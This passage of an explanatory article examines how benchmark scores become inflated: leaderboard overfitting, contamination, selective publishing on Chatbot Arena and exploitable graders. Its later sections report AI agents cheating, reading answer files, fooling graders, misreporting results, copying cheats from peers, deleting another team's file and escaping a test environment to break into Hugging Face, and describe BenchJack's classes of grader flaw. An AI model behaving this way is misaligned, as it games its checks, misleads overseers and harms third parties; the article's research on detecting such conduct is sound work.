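Blum and Hardt also describe a version that sets its own margin. It compares the new submission with the best one item by item, finds the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires a lead of more than s/√n. They offer this rule as a heuristic, without proof, and tested it against the boosting attack on 4,000 labels. The attacker could vote only with lists that had set a new record, because the replies to the others didn't show how good they were. Records become rarer as the best score rises. Even with no margin, 500 random lists set only about seven records on average, while an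 ordinary leaderboard would identify about 250 lists that got at least half the labels right. The final score was no more inflated than the score of the luckiest random list would be.

This version did little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt replayed the 1,785 submissions from their Kaggle competition through it, only a few of the top ten places changed.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder also explains why overfitting is sometimes mild on leaderboards that show exact scores. An analyst who checks only whether the latest model is well above the previous best is in effect using a Ladder, however many decimal places are shown. This seems plausible for ImageNet, where a new method had to beat the previous best on one headline number. But Blum and Hardt did not observe how researchers use scores. An optimiser that keeps every change worth a tenth of a point also lacks this protection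 against overfitting.

### Models that fail on the same items

The union bound adds up each model's chance of getting a misleading score, without accounting for overlap between models. But models make many of the same mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images. Models with the same accuracies would have agreed on only 62 percent if their errors had been unrelated.

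If the test set happens to contain too many easy images, similar models will all score too high for the same reason, so testing a second one adds little new risk. Mania and colleagues calculated that, for models of average accuracy, the ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 models to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with a 95 percent chance that every score is within one point of the true one. Taking the similarity between models into account allows about four times as many.

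A fourfold increase in the number of models a test set can support is small, because that number grows exponentially with the size of the test set. Adding roughly 10 percent more images would achieve the same increase. The calculation also assumes that someone chose all the models in advance. Mania and colleagues proved that similarity can help with adaptive choices too, but only if the models an optimiser *might* have submitted are similar enough, which is much harder to check. Similarity is probably part of the explanation, but it can't account for most of the difference between the worst case and the Kaggle results.

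### Recipes that fit in 32 tokens

Suppose that everything a developer learned from the test set fits into a message of b bits. There are at most 2ᵇ such messages, so for given training data they can lead to at most 2ᵇ models. The usual argument then limits the error to

√((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The Ladder's record of rises is one such message. A short description of how to train the model is another, even if the developer looked at thousands of scores before arriving at it.

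This is hard to test on people, because they can't forget what they have seen. An AI agent can start with no knowledge of earlier runs except what is in its instructions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports a test of the idea that used such agents on eight data sets, including census records, ImageNet, and sets for image generation and language modelling. On each, an agent called the explorer, running Claude Opus, repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on hidden validation items. The validation set served as the reused test set, and a separate held-out set supplied the fresh data.

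Each time the explorer reached a new best score, another agent read its logs and wrote a recipe of at most 64 or 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A third agent, the reproducer, received the recipe and the training data but had no access to the validation set or to the explorer's code and logs.

Given a 32-token recipe, the reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 new bests. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues also tried an empty recipe on six data sets. With it, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the later gains depended on the recipe. One language-modelling recipe, for a design with about 30 non-standard choices, still worked when cut to 16 tokens. At 8 tokens it left out the batch size and other settings, and the model was clearly worse.

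The test for a match was lenient, because the reproducer could fall short by 5 percent of the explorer's result. At 94 percent accuracy that is 4.7 points, more than the inflation found in most Kaggle competitions, so a point or two of overfitting could have gone undetected in the 38 matches. The explorers' own results are stronger evidence against overfitting, because their validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout.

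A short recipe also doesn't prove that the work was honest. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, 32 of them can carry about 530 bits, enough to record which of 500 coin-toss lists to combine in a boosting attack. With that vocabulary and 5,000 validation items, the formal guarantee for a 32-token recipe only limits the error to about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues point out that this count treats every string of tokens as equally possible, while the agents wrote in a shorthand with far fewer choices. Their example recipes list familiar layer sizes, learning rates and optimisation methods, which leave little room for hidden answers.

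### One bit at a time

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer after each submission only whether the model had beaten the best so far. This is a Ladder with no margin and no reported scores. They set limits of 50 submissions and 7 improvements before starting.

The first submission always counts as an improvement. A record with j improvements is therefore determined by which j − 1 of the other 49 submissions succeeded, and the number of possible records is Nⱼ = C(49, j − 1), the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from 49. Dividing the 5 percent chance of failure equally among the seven possible improvements gives an error limit of

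εⱼ = √(ln(2Nⱼ / (0.05/7)) / (2n)).

With 5,000 validation items, the limit is 2.4 points for the first improvement, where only one record is possible, and 4.7 points for the seventh, where about 14 million are possible. If the explorer had seen 50 exact scores, the cruder count would give a limit of about 21 points.

A tighter inequality for right-or-wrong scores narrows these limits further. On the five classification data sets, the limits ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and held-out scores ranged from 0 to 1.9 points. The limits assume that the agent's training did not include the validation items.

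On all eight data sets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as explorers that saw exact scores, or slightly better. This suggests that most of the useful information in a score is whether the model improved, which supports Blum and Hardt's explanation. It does not show that developers who see exact scores ignore the extra digits.

### When agents can see the answers

The same kind of agent overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave it the validation items with their answers and told it that its "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise the validation result. They also made overfitting easier on five of the eight tasks by using a smaller validation set (CIFAR-10's was cut from 5,000 images to 200), and also adding wrong labels on two of them.

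For 38 of 102 new best results, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result, in relative terms. An accuracy of 88 percent is 10 percent better than one of 80 percent, for example. The agents had trained on the validation data, some by fine-tuning a finished model on it and others by mixing it into the training set.

These gains disappeared when the agents' methods were reduced to 128-token recipes. In all 38 cases, the reproducer fell more than 5 percent short of the explorer's validation result. It also fell short in 6 of the other 64 cases, which were false alarms.

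Training on the answers is a much cruder way to overfit than learning from scores. The runs also differed from the earlier experiments in access, instructions and, on most tasks, data, so they do not show how much each change contributed. But every exploit needed direct access to the validation data, which suggests that the small gaps in the earlier experiments depended heavily on what the agents could see. Bertran and colleagues did not test an intermediate case with exact scores, a small hidden test set and an instruction to maximise the score at any cost.

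### Many ways to be best

The Ladder works because a single best score can rise only so many times. Language-model benchmarks often report separate scores for mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks, and different users weight these scores differently. Allouah and Duchi studied a leaderboard that has to track the best score under every possible weighting.

Suppose that a benchmark has two parts and three models arrive in this order:

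| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 50% |

B beats A by 10 points under equal weights. C does not beat B on that measure, so a Ladder for the overall score would report no change. But for someone who needs only a coding model, C would be better by 30 points. A leaderboard that serves every user has to report C as well, and doing so gives developers more information about the test set.

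Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the largest number of models that can become best one after another, each by a fixed margin under some weighting of the criteria. With one criterion, the capacity is about one divided by the margin. With d criteria and every weighting allowed, it can grow exponentially with d. Once d reaches a constant multiple of log k, each of k submissions can be a new best, so reporting only new bests no longer limits what the leaderboard reveals.

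This changes how large the test set must be to keep the best scores accurate. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions. When the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k, the required size grows in proportion to √k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. The √k rate matches the earlier limit of about n² adaptive questions on n items, since n = √k when k = n².

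Allouah and Duchi proved that the √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard hides the scores and only names a nearly best model for each weighting. Restricting the weightings helps much more. If users compare models on only one criterion at a time, a leaderboard with ten criteria and a one-point margin can have at most 1,001 new bests.

The Frontier Ladder extends the Ladder to many criteria. It keeps a submission's scores only if they improve on the best result by a margin under at least one weighting of the criteria, and it adds random noise to what it releases. The test-set size it needs also grows with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but the multiplier can grow exponentially with that number.

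These results describe worst-case growth without specifying the constants, so they don't show whether the five to ten criteria on a typical leaderboard are enough to cause trouble. To test this, Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks.

The attacker picked two real models that tended to fail on different questions. Each submission was a router, a rule that sent each question to one of the two models at random. After thousands of submissions, the attacker built a final router by majority vote, much as in the boosting attack. Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. With overall feedback, the leaderboard reported a score only when it set a new overall record. With task feedback, it reported a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one.

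They ran 250 trials on each benchmark, with 2,048 routers per trial on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. The score gap is the largest difference, at any point in a trial, between the reported best score and the best score on held-back questions. The table gives its 90th percentile, so nine trials in ten had a gap no larger than the figure shown. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones.

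| Benchmark | Score gap, task feedback | Score gap, overall feedback | False winners, task feedback | False winners, overall feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 100% | 61.2% |
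| Average | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-back questions in any trial. Task feedback roughly doubled both the average gap and the rate of false winners.

Overall feedback still produced a false winner in nearly half the trials. This version lacked the Ladder's margin, so it reported every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4 percent with overall feedback, but only to 66.8 percent with task feedback. Larger margins reduced the rates further, though they could also hide real improvements.

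Nobody develops a language model by submitting thousands of random routers, so these rates are a poor guide to how often real leaderboards have the wrong winner. But they do weaken the argument that today's benchmarks can be trusted because ImageNet held up well. The Ladder explanation depends on researchers competing mainly on one number, as they did on ImageNet.

### How far automated search overfits

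Programs can test many more versions of a system than people can, and researchers have begun to measure how this affects scores. In most of their studies, the program receives scores on a validation set, and the researchers check the result on separate test data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the gap between the two scores "the winner's curse in adaptive benchmarking", because the winning version usually owes some of its validation score to luck.

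The gaps have been moderate for agents that do machine learning research. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 18 research tasks, three times each, with 100 experiments per run. They expressed each improvement as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores. The agents' average improvements on test data ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. The average differences between validation and test improvements ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, or about 13 to 30 percent of each agent's test improvement. These differences are absolute values, so they include runs in which the test result was better, and overfitting can explain only part of them.

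Longer runs have sometimes made agents worse. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested a research agent from Meta on 30 Kaggle competitions. When the agent split the data and calculated its own validation scores, its test results peaked early and then declined. The team then used a fixed split, hid the validation answers and calculated the scores outside the agent. These changes raised its average percentile on the Kaggle leaderboards by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, and its results kept improving.

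Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the earlier decline came mostly from unreliable scoring. An agent that divides the data differently each time can keep a poor model because of one lucky division, and a bug that reports a perfect score can stop further progress. They checked for ordinary overfitting by choosing the final model with either the data that had guided the search or data kept out of it, and found little difference. Choosing by the test results would have gained about 4 more percentile points. They warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

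*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for agents that choose badly among their own models. Agents design a separate validation split in each run, so scores from different runs are not comparable. If this is right, the gap should grow with the number of different splits, not the number of submissions, but the paper does not test this.

Agents can also make real progress without access to the test data. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave four coding agents only the training and validation data from 20 scientific benchmarks. At least one agent beat the best published result on every benchmark's hidden test set. Most gains came from familiar engineering, such as tuning learning rates or using larger models, as the compressibility explanation would predict. In an earlier pilot that used the original research code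 and data without these safeguards, agents cheated or misreported results on 5 of 12 tasks.

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured how the gap grows with the length of a search. They found that Orcetra, their program for trying many standard models on a table of data, had been choosing among the models by their test scores. This inflated its accuracy by an amount that grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 points. A simple formula for the best of K independent scores, σ√(2 ln K), where σ is the sampling error of one score, predicted about five times as much. They attribute the difference to the shared test items, because luck that raises every candidate's score equally does not affect which one is chosen.

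Even a quarter of a point can affect a close contest. In Zhang and Zhao's re-run, Orcetra selected on test data and won on 59.4 percent of the data sets against two rival programs that did not. With the test data hidden and computing time equalised, it won on 34.3 percent. Zhang and Zhao attribute 4.8 points of that fall to selection on the test set and most of the rest to Orcetra's extra computing time.

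Searches on small validation sets have produced much larger gaps. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) studied programs that search for better prompts by trying different worked examples on a language model. On LiveBench-Math, a longer search of 1,860 trial runs raised validation accuracy but lowered accuracy on held-out questions, leaving gaps of 20.95 and 13.50 points in single runs. On HoVer, a fact-checking task, the gaps stayed at or below 3.3 points even with a larger search. The largest gap, at least 44 points, was on IFBench, a test of following instructions, where the validation set was small and the search had already pushed the validation score close to the maximum. Validation questions that did not represent the test questions well may explain some of these gaps, but they would not explain why held-out accuracy fell as the search went on.

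In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent overfitted almost completely after a short search. It had to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from that model's results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and saw its average prediction error after each attempt. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00. Bertran's explorers with one-bit feedback made up to 50 submissions and showed gaps of less than 2 points. However, they had at least 5,000 validation items, while this agent tuned its method to six models.

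## How learned systems reach a high score by other routes

All the limits so far depend on the number of submissions. They assume that a model gets information about the test items only through scores, and that the grader (the program, test suite or judging model that turns a system's output into a score) works properly. On a test of 4,000 items, the basic formula gives an error of about 2 points for a single submission. But a model that has memorised all 4,000 answers can score 100 percent on its first submission, whatever its true score.

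*The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes that a measured score reflects the true one only if the test data are independent of the model. Repeated scoring weakens this independence slowly, while training on the test items destroys it at once. A faulty grader can make scores misleading even when the test data are independent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game*, write that reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task, appears in leading models "without overfitting". If they are right, limiting submissions does little to fix the main weakness of today's benchmarks.

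### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally, because language models learn from huge collections of web text and many benchmarks are on the web. A contaminated model resembles a saved input that slows quicksort, since both are prepared in advance and work as long as the target stays the same.

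Suppose that a model's true score is p, that it has memorised a share c of the test items, and that it gets all of those right. Its measured score is then

c + (1 − c)p = p + c(1 − p).

A model with a true score of 60 percent that has memorised a quarter of the test items scores 70 percent. A model with a true score of 90 percent gains only 2.5 points from the same amount of memorising, because it would have answered most of those items correctly anyway. Contamination therefore helps weak models more than strong ones. If the first model had memorised 40 percent of the items, it would score 76 percent and overtake an uncontaminated model with a true score of 70 percent.

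The usual way to measure contamination is to write new items that match the old ones and compare the scores. Suppose a model gets 70 percent on 1,000 old questions and 60 percent on 1,000 new ones. The standard error of that 10-point gap is about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the new questions may be harder. Recht and colleagues faced the same problem with their new ImageNet test set.

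A model trained before the old questions were published can serve as a control. If it scores 55 percent on the old questions and 52 on the new, difficulty probably explains about 3 of the 10 points and contamination the other 7. The sampling error in those 7 points is about 3 points if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, and less if they tend to fail on the same questions. A thousand questions are therefore enough to detect heavy contamination, but not a point or two of it. The comparison also assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which was not true of the ImageNet models.

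Training on material similar to the test can raise a score even if the material contains none of the test items. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies to their prompt. They trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share from Chatbot Arena. When that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts of the same kind, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks.

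Arena, the organisation that runs the website, objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show that the same training would win more votes from people. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6 percent correlation with those on Chatbot Arena. But that correlation describes models in general, and it might not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt. The experiment is good evidence of how much familiarity with the kind of prompt used can raise a score on a fixed test, but weaker evidence about the public leaderboard.

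An agent with internet access may not need to memorise answers, because it can look them up during the test. This affects the score in the same way as contamination in the strict sense, but is easier to measure because the agent's logs record the search. SWE-bench Verified, for example, asks agents to repair real faults in open-source software, and NIST explains that newer versions of that software already contain the repairs. Wang and colleagues report that a model called IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4 percent on SWE-bench and had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the software's recorded history. Those answers account for about 20 points of its score, though it might have found some of them without copying.

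In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every log. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched for published solutions, and others read answer files from the test system. In an earlier check of 40 tasks from Cybench, another cybersecurity benchmark, NIST found only four solutions taken from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

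### Publishing the best of many private versions

Singh and colleagues also examined how Chatbot Arena's operators let a company test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only the one it released. They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 versions on the site under anonymous names, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The researchers found no privately tested models from universities.

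Chatbot Arena's scores work like chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means voters should prefer the higher-rated model by odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 means they should prefer it about 64 percent of the time. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, the sampling error of a model's score is about 347/√n points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000.

Suppose that a company tests m versions that are all equally good. Each score is the same true value plus an independent error, and the company publishes the highest. The expected excess is

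σ · e(m),

where σ is the sampling error of one score and e(m) is the average maximum of m draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Versions tested | e(m) | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
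| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

As with any set of models chosen in advance, the excess grows slowly with the number tested.

Singh and colleagues tried this by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly answered that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. With about 1,000 votes each, identical models typically score about 15 points apart. But a company that can publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

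The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Arena's simulation gave about 11 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes. The table's estimate of 14 points is close to Arena's, so luck alone is very unlikely to produce a gain of 100 points.

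Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains most of the gap between the two simulations. The larger figures combine luck with real differences between versions, and part of a benchmark's purpose is to help a company find its best version. If the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and each version gets 3,000 votes, a rough calculation shows that the top version should score about 42 points above the average, with only about 4 of those points due to luck.

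The other 38 points represent a real ability to win votes on Chatbot Arena, which is not always the same as being more useful. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users with typical questions, not long or consequential work. Private testing can also make a weaker family of models appear stronger, because one company enters the best of 27 versions while its rival enters its only one. If customers can use the winning version, the comparison still tells them about that product, though it may mislead them about which company generally builds better models. Singh and colleagues add that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one on sale, while Arena says it publishes scores only for publicly available models.

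A score that is too high by luck gets closer to the true value as people keep voting. If it starts 14 points too high after 3,000 votes and those votes stay in the average, it should be about 7 points too high after 3,000 new votes and about 3 after 12,000 new votes. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. A fixed test set has no new votes to correct a lucky score.

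The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address companies hiding their other scores. Readers who see only the best score cannot tell whether it came from one attempt or 27. Arena said its rules had been public since March 2024 and let any developer test as many versions as the site could handle. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Singh and several of her co-authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its main product.

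Testing more private versions also yields more data. When Singh and colleagues tested three private versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. A company could train its next model on those prompts, so private testing can lead to the kind of gain they measured on ArenaHard.

### Defects in the grader

Agent benchmarks give an AI system a task, such as repairing a program or booking a flight on a copy of a website, and then run a grader to check the result. Wang and colleagues collected reported cases of agents fooling these graders and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to search for such flaws, and ran it on ten popular benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks. The last column of the table shows how many benchmarks failed mainly because of each class of flaw. Some benchmarks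 had two main causes.

| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share a working environment | 4 |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solutions | 2 |
| Unsafe execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent supplies | 2 |
| Open instructions to a judge | The agent's text can influence a judging model | 0 |
| Weak matching | The grader accepts superficially similar text | 1 |
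| Gaps in the scoring rules | The agent can meet the rules without doing the task | 1 |
| Misplaced trust | The grader believes results that the agent could have changed | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | 0 |

BenchJack first maps how a benchmark runs and where the grader handles anything the agent controls. It then searches for the eight kinds of flaw and tries to build a program that gets the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The program must run the benchmark in the official way, using only information and actions available to a model under test.

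BenchJack found 219 flaws and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it succeeded on fewer than 90 percent of the tasks because they were too varied for one method. The number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger because many affected only one task, and a single flaw shared by every task can do far more damage than dozens of such flaws.

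Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched the repaired versions for new exploits, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among those that remained highly exploitable, because their designs relied too heavily on things the agent being tested could change, and small code repairs could not fix this.

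The team continued with the four benchmarks that had responded well: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of repair and renewed attack, fewer than 10 percent of tasks were exploitable on each benchmark, and none were exploitable on WebArena or OSWorld.

Zero here means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The coding product Claude Code ran both the attacker and the repairer, so both may have missed the same flaws. Bentley and McIlroy's sort had also passed all its tests before McIlroy's program slowed it. Unlike introsort, the repaired benchmarks have no proof that covers every possible attack.

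The audit also does not show how often real scores are false, because BenchJack was built to look for exploits, while most models are asked to do the task. Finding that out requires watching models that have not been told to cheat.

### How often models cheat unprompted

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists some rates that are not on the tracker's front page.

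| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a grader. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. The cheating rates therefore reflect how reliably an agent stays within the rules more than how many points cheating adds to its benchmark scores.

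The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated at least once and that most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the share of runs with a cheating attempt ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts in 475 runs. The institute's staff read the logs before publishing capability results, so these attempts did not count as successes. Reading the logs is slow, and checking the models' written reasoning did not catch every case.

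Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis repeated his test twice, first asking models to solve the tasks legitimately, then listing forbidden behaviour and warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent with ordinary instructions to 8.5 percent with the strictest ones. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often after a warning.

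These rates are hard to compare because each test offers different opportunities to cheat and counts cheating differently. People and judging models can also miss cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting loopholes in its tasks and using a program to detect when an agent exploits them. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

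### Cheating that spreads between agents

How often a model cheats can also change greatly with what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

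Agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of their code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this largely to a statement in the instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given this statement cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

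Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against later cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. The record marked the code as rejected but also contained a way to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled and 82 percent if it was labeled "accepted".

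Models differed sharply in how they responded to seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw one in 84 cases, never cheated, and reported the faulty test each time. The spread of cheating is therefore not inevitable, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model.

Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 percent against 32 percent. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2 percent of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

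The models themselves did not change during these experiments, so any habit lasted only as long as the text in the agent's context. The tasks also gave agents an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because no agent could pass every test honestly. The percentages are therefore not estimates for ordinary work, but they show that a model's rate of cheating when tested alone can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a team.

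Google DeepMind saw a similar spread on tasks not designed to force a choice between failing and cheating. The technology website tbreak describes an experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and shared their results in a library. One agent found a weakness in the proof checker, and within 27 minutes false proofs covered all the remaining open problems. Some of the other agents noticed, warned their peers and refused to continue.

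### What sorting has no counterpart for

A program can check a sort's result exactly by comparing each item with the next, which takes n − 1 comparisons, and confirming that the list contains the same items as before. It can also count the comparisons the sort made, which shows whether an attack worked. Most agent benchmarks can check only part of what they ask for. A test suite runs a program on only some inputs, and in Vaid's experiments it rejected every correct program. Fully checking a formal mathematical proof is closer to checking a sort, but DeepMind's agents faced a simplified checker that did only part of the full check.

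An agent may also be able to interfere with the program that scores it, which a list of numbers cannot do to the program that times a sort. Even in McIlroy's live attack, the comparison function can only return the results of the comparisons the sort requests. An agent can write files, run commands and use the internet, sometimes on the same machine as the grader. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

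McIlroy's program carries nothing over from one run to the next, because every item's value starts out undecided again. A trained model can store the answers to thousands of test items and learn a general habit of looking for shortcuts. Developers often train models by rewarding successful results, and NIST explains that they have to design the training tasks carefully so that models do not learn unintended ways to earn the reward. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study in August 2026 found that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A faulty grader can therefore do lasting harm if developers use it for training, whereas a slow list delays only the sort that receives it. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have the same effect if it later entered a model's training data.

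## Whether a benchmark can be randomised as a pivot can

A random pivot protects quicksort from a saved list because the sort draws it after the attacker has committed to the list. The draw takes almost no computation, since the program only has to generate a number and pick an item it already holds. A benchmark's organiser also chooses test items at random, but only once, before anyone submits a model. Every model is then tested on the same items, much as every run of quicksort from a stored seed uses the same pivots. The obvious remedy is to draw again for each model, but new test items are harder to obtain than new pivots.

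### Items drawn after the model is final

Suppose a developer freezes a model and the organiser then draws n new items from the source. The developer may have seen thousands of scores on older items, but the new items had no influence on the model. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies again in its simplest form. With 4,000 items, the error limit returns to 2.1 points, however many models the developer submitted before.

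That guarantee covers one score. If the developer changes the model in response, the next score needs a new draw of items. Being 95 percent confident that 500 such scores are all within 5 points of the truth takes about 2,000 new items per submission, or a million in total. If the developer had chosen all 500 models in advance, a single set of 2,000 would have been enough.

An organiser could save items by drawing each submission's test at random from a fixed pool, much as quicksort draws a random pivot from its list, but an optimiser who keeps submitting could still fit the pool. If the pool holds 40,000 items and each submission faces a random 4,000 of them, the score estimates how well the model does on the whole pool. The random selection only adds noise to that estimate, about 0.6 percentage points for a model that gets 80 percent right. Quicksort can safely reuse its items because it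 only has to sort that list, whereas a benchmark score is supposed to describe performance on items outside the pool.

### Hidden test sets

Many organisers keep the test items secret instead. Developers then can't train on the items directly, but they still learn from the scores, which are all the boosting attack uses.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by the remedy each one defeats. Keeping the test items secret prevents only the first type.

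| Type | What reaches the model | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test items or their answers | Keeping the items out of training data |
| Derivative | The documents from which someone wrote the items | Controlling the sources, or asking questions that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome that an item asks the model to predict | Asking about matters still unresolved when training ended |
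| Distributional | Many other items with the same pattern | Altering or regenerating the items |
| Acquired | Answers that the model finds during the test | Isolating the run and reading its logs |

A private genetics test built from published case reports, for example, is compromised from the start if the model has read the reports.

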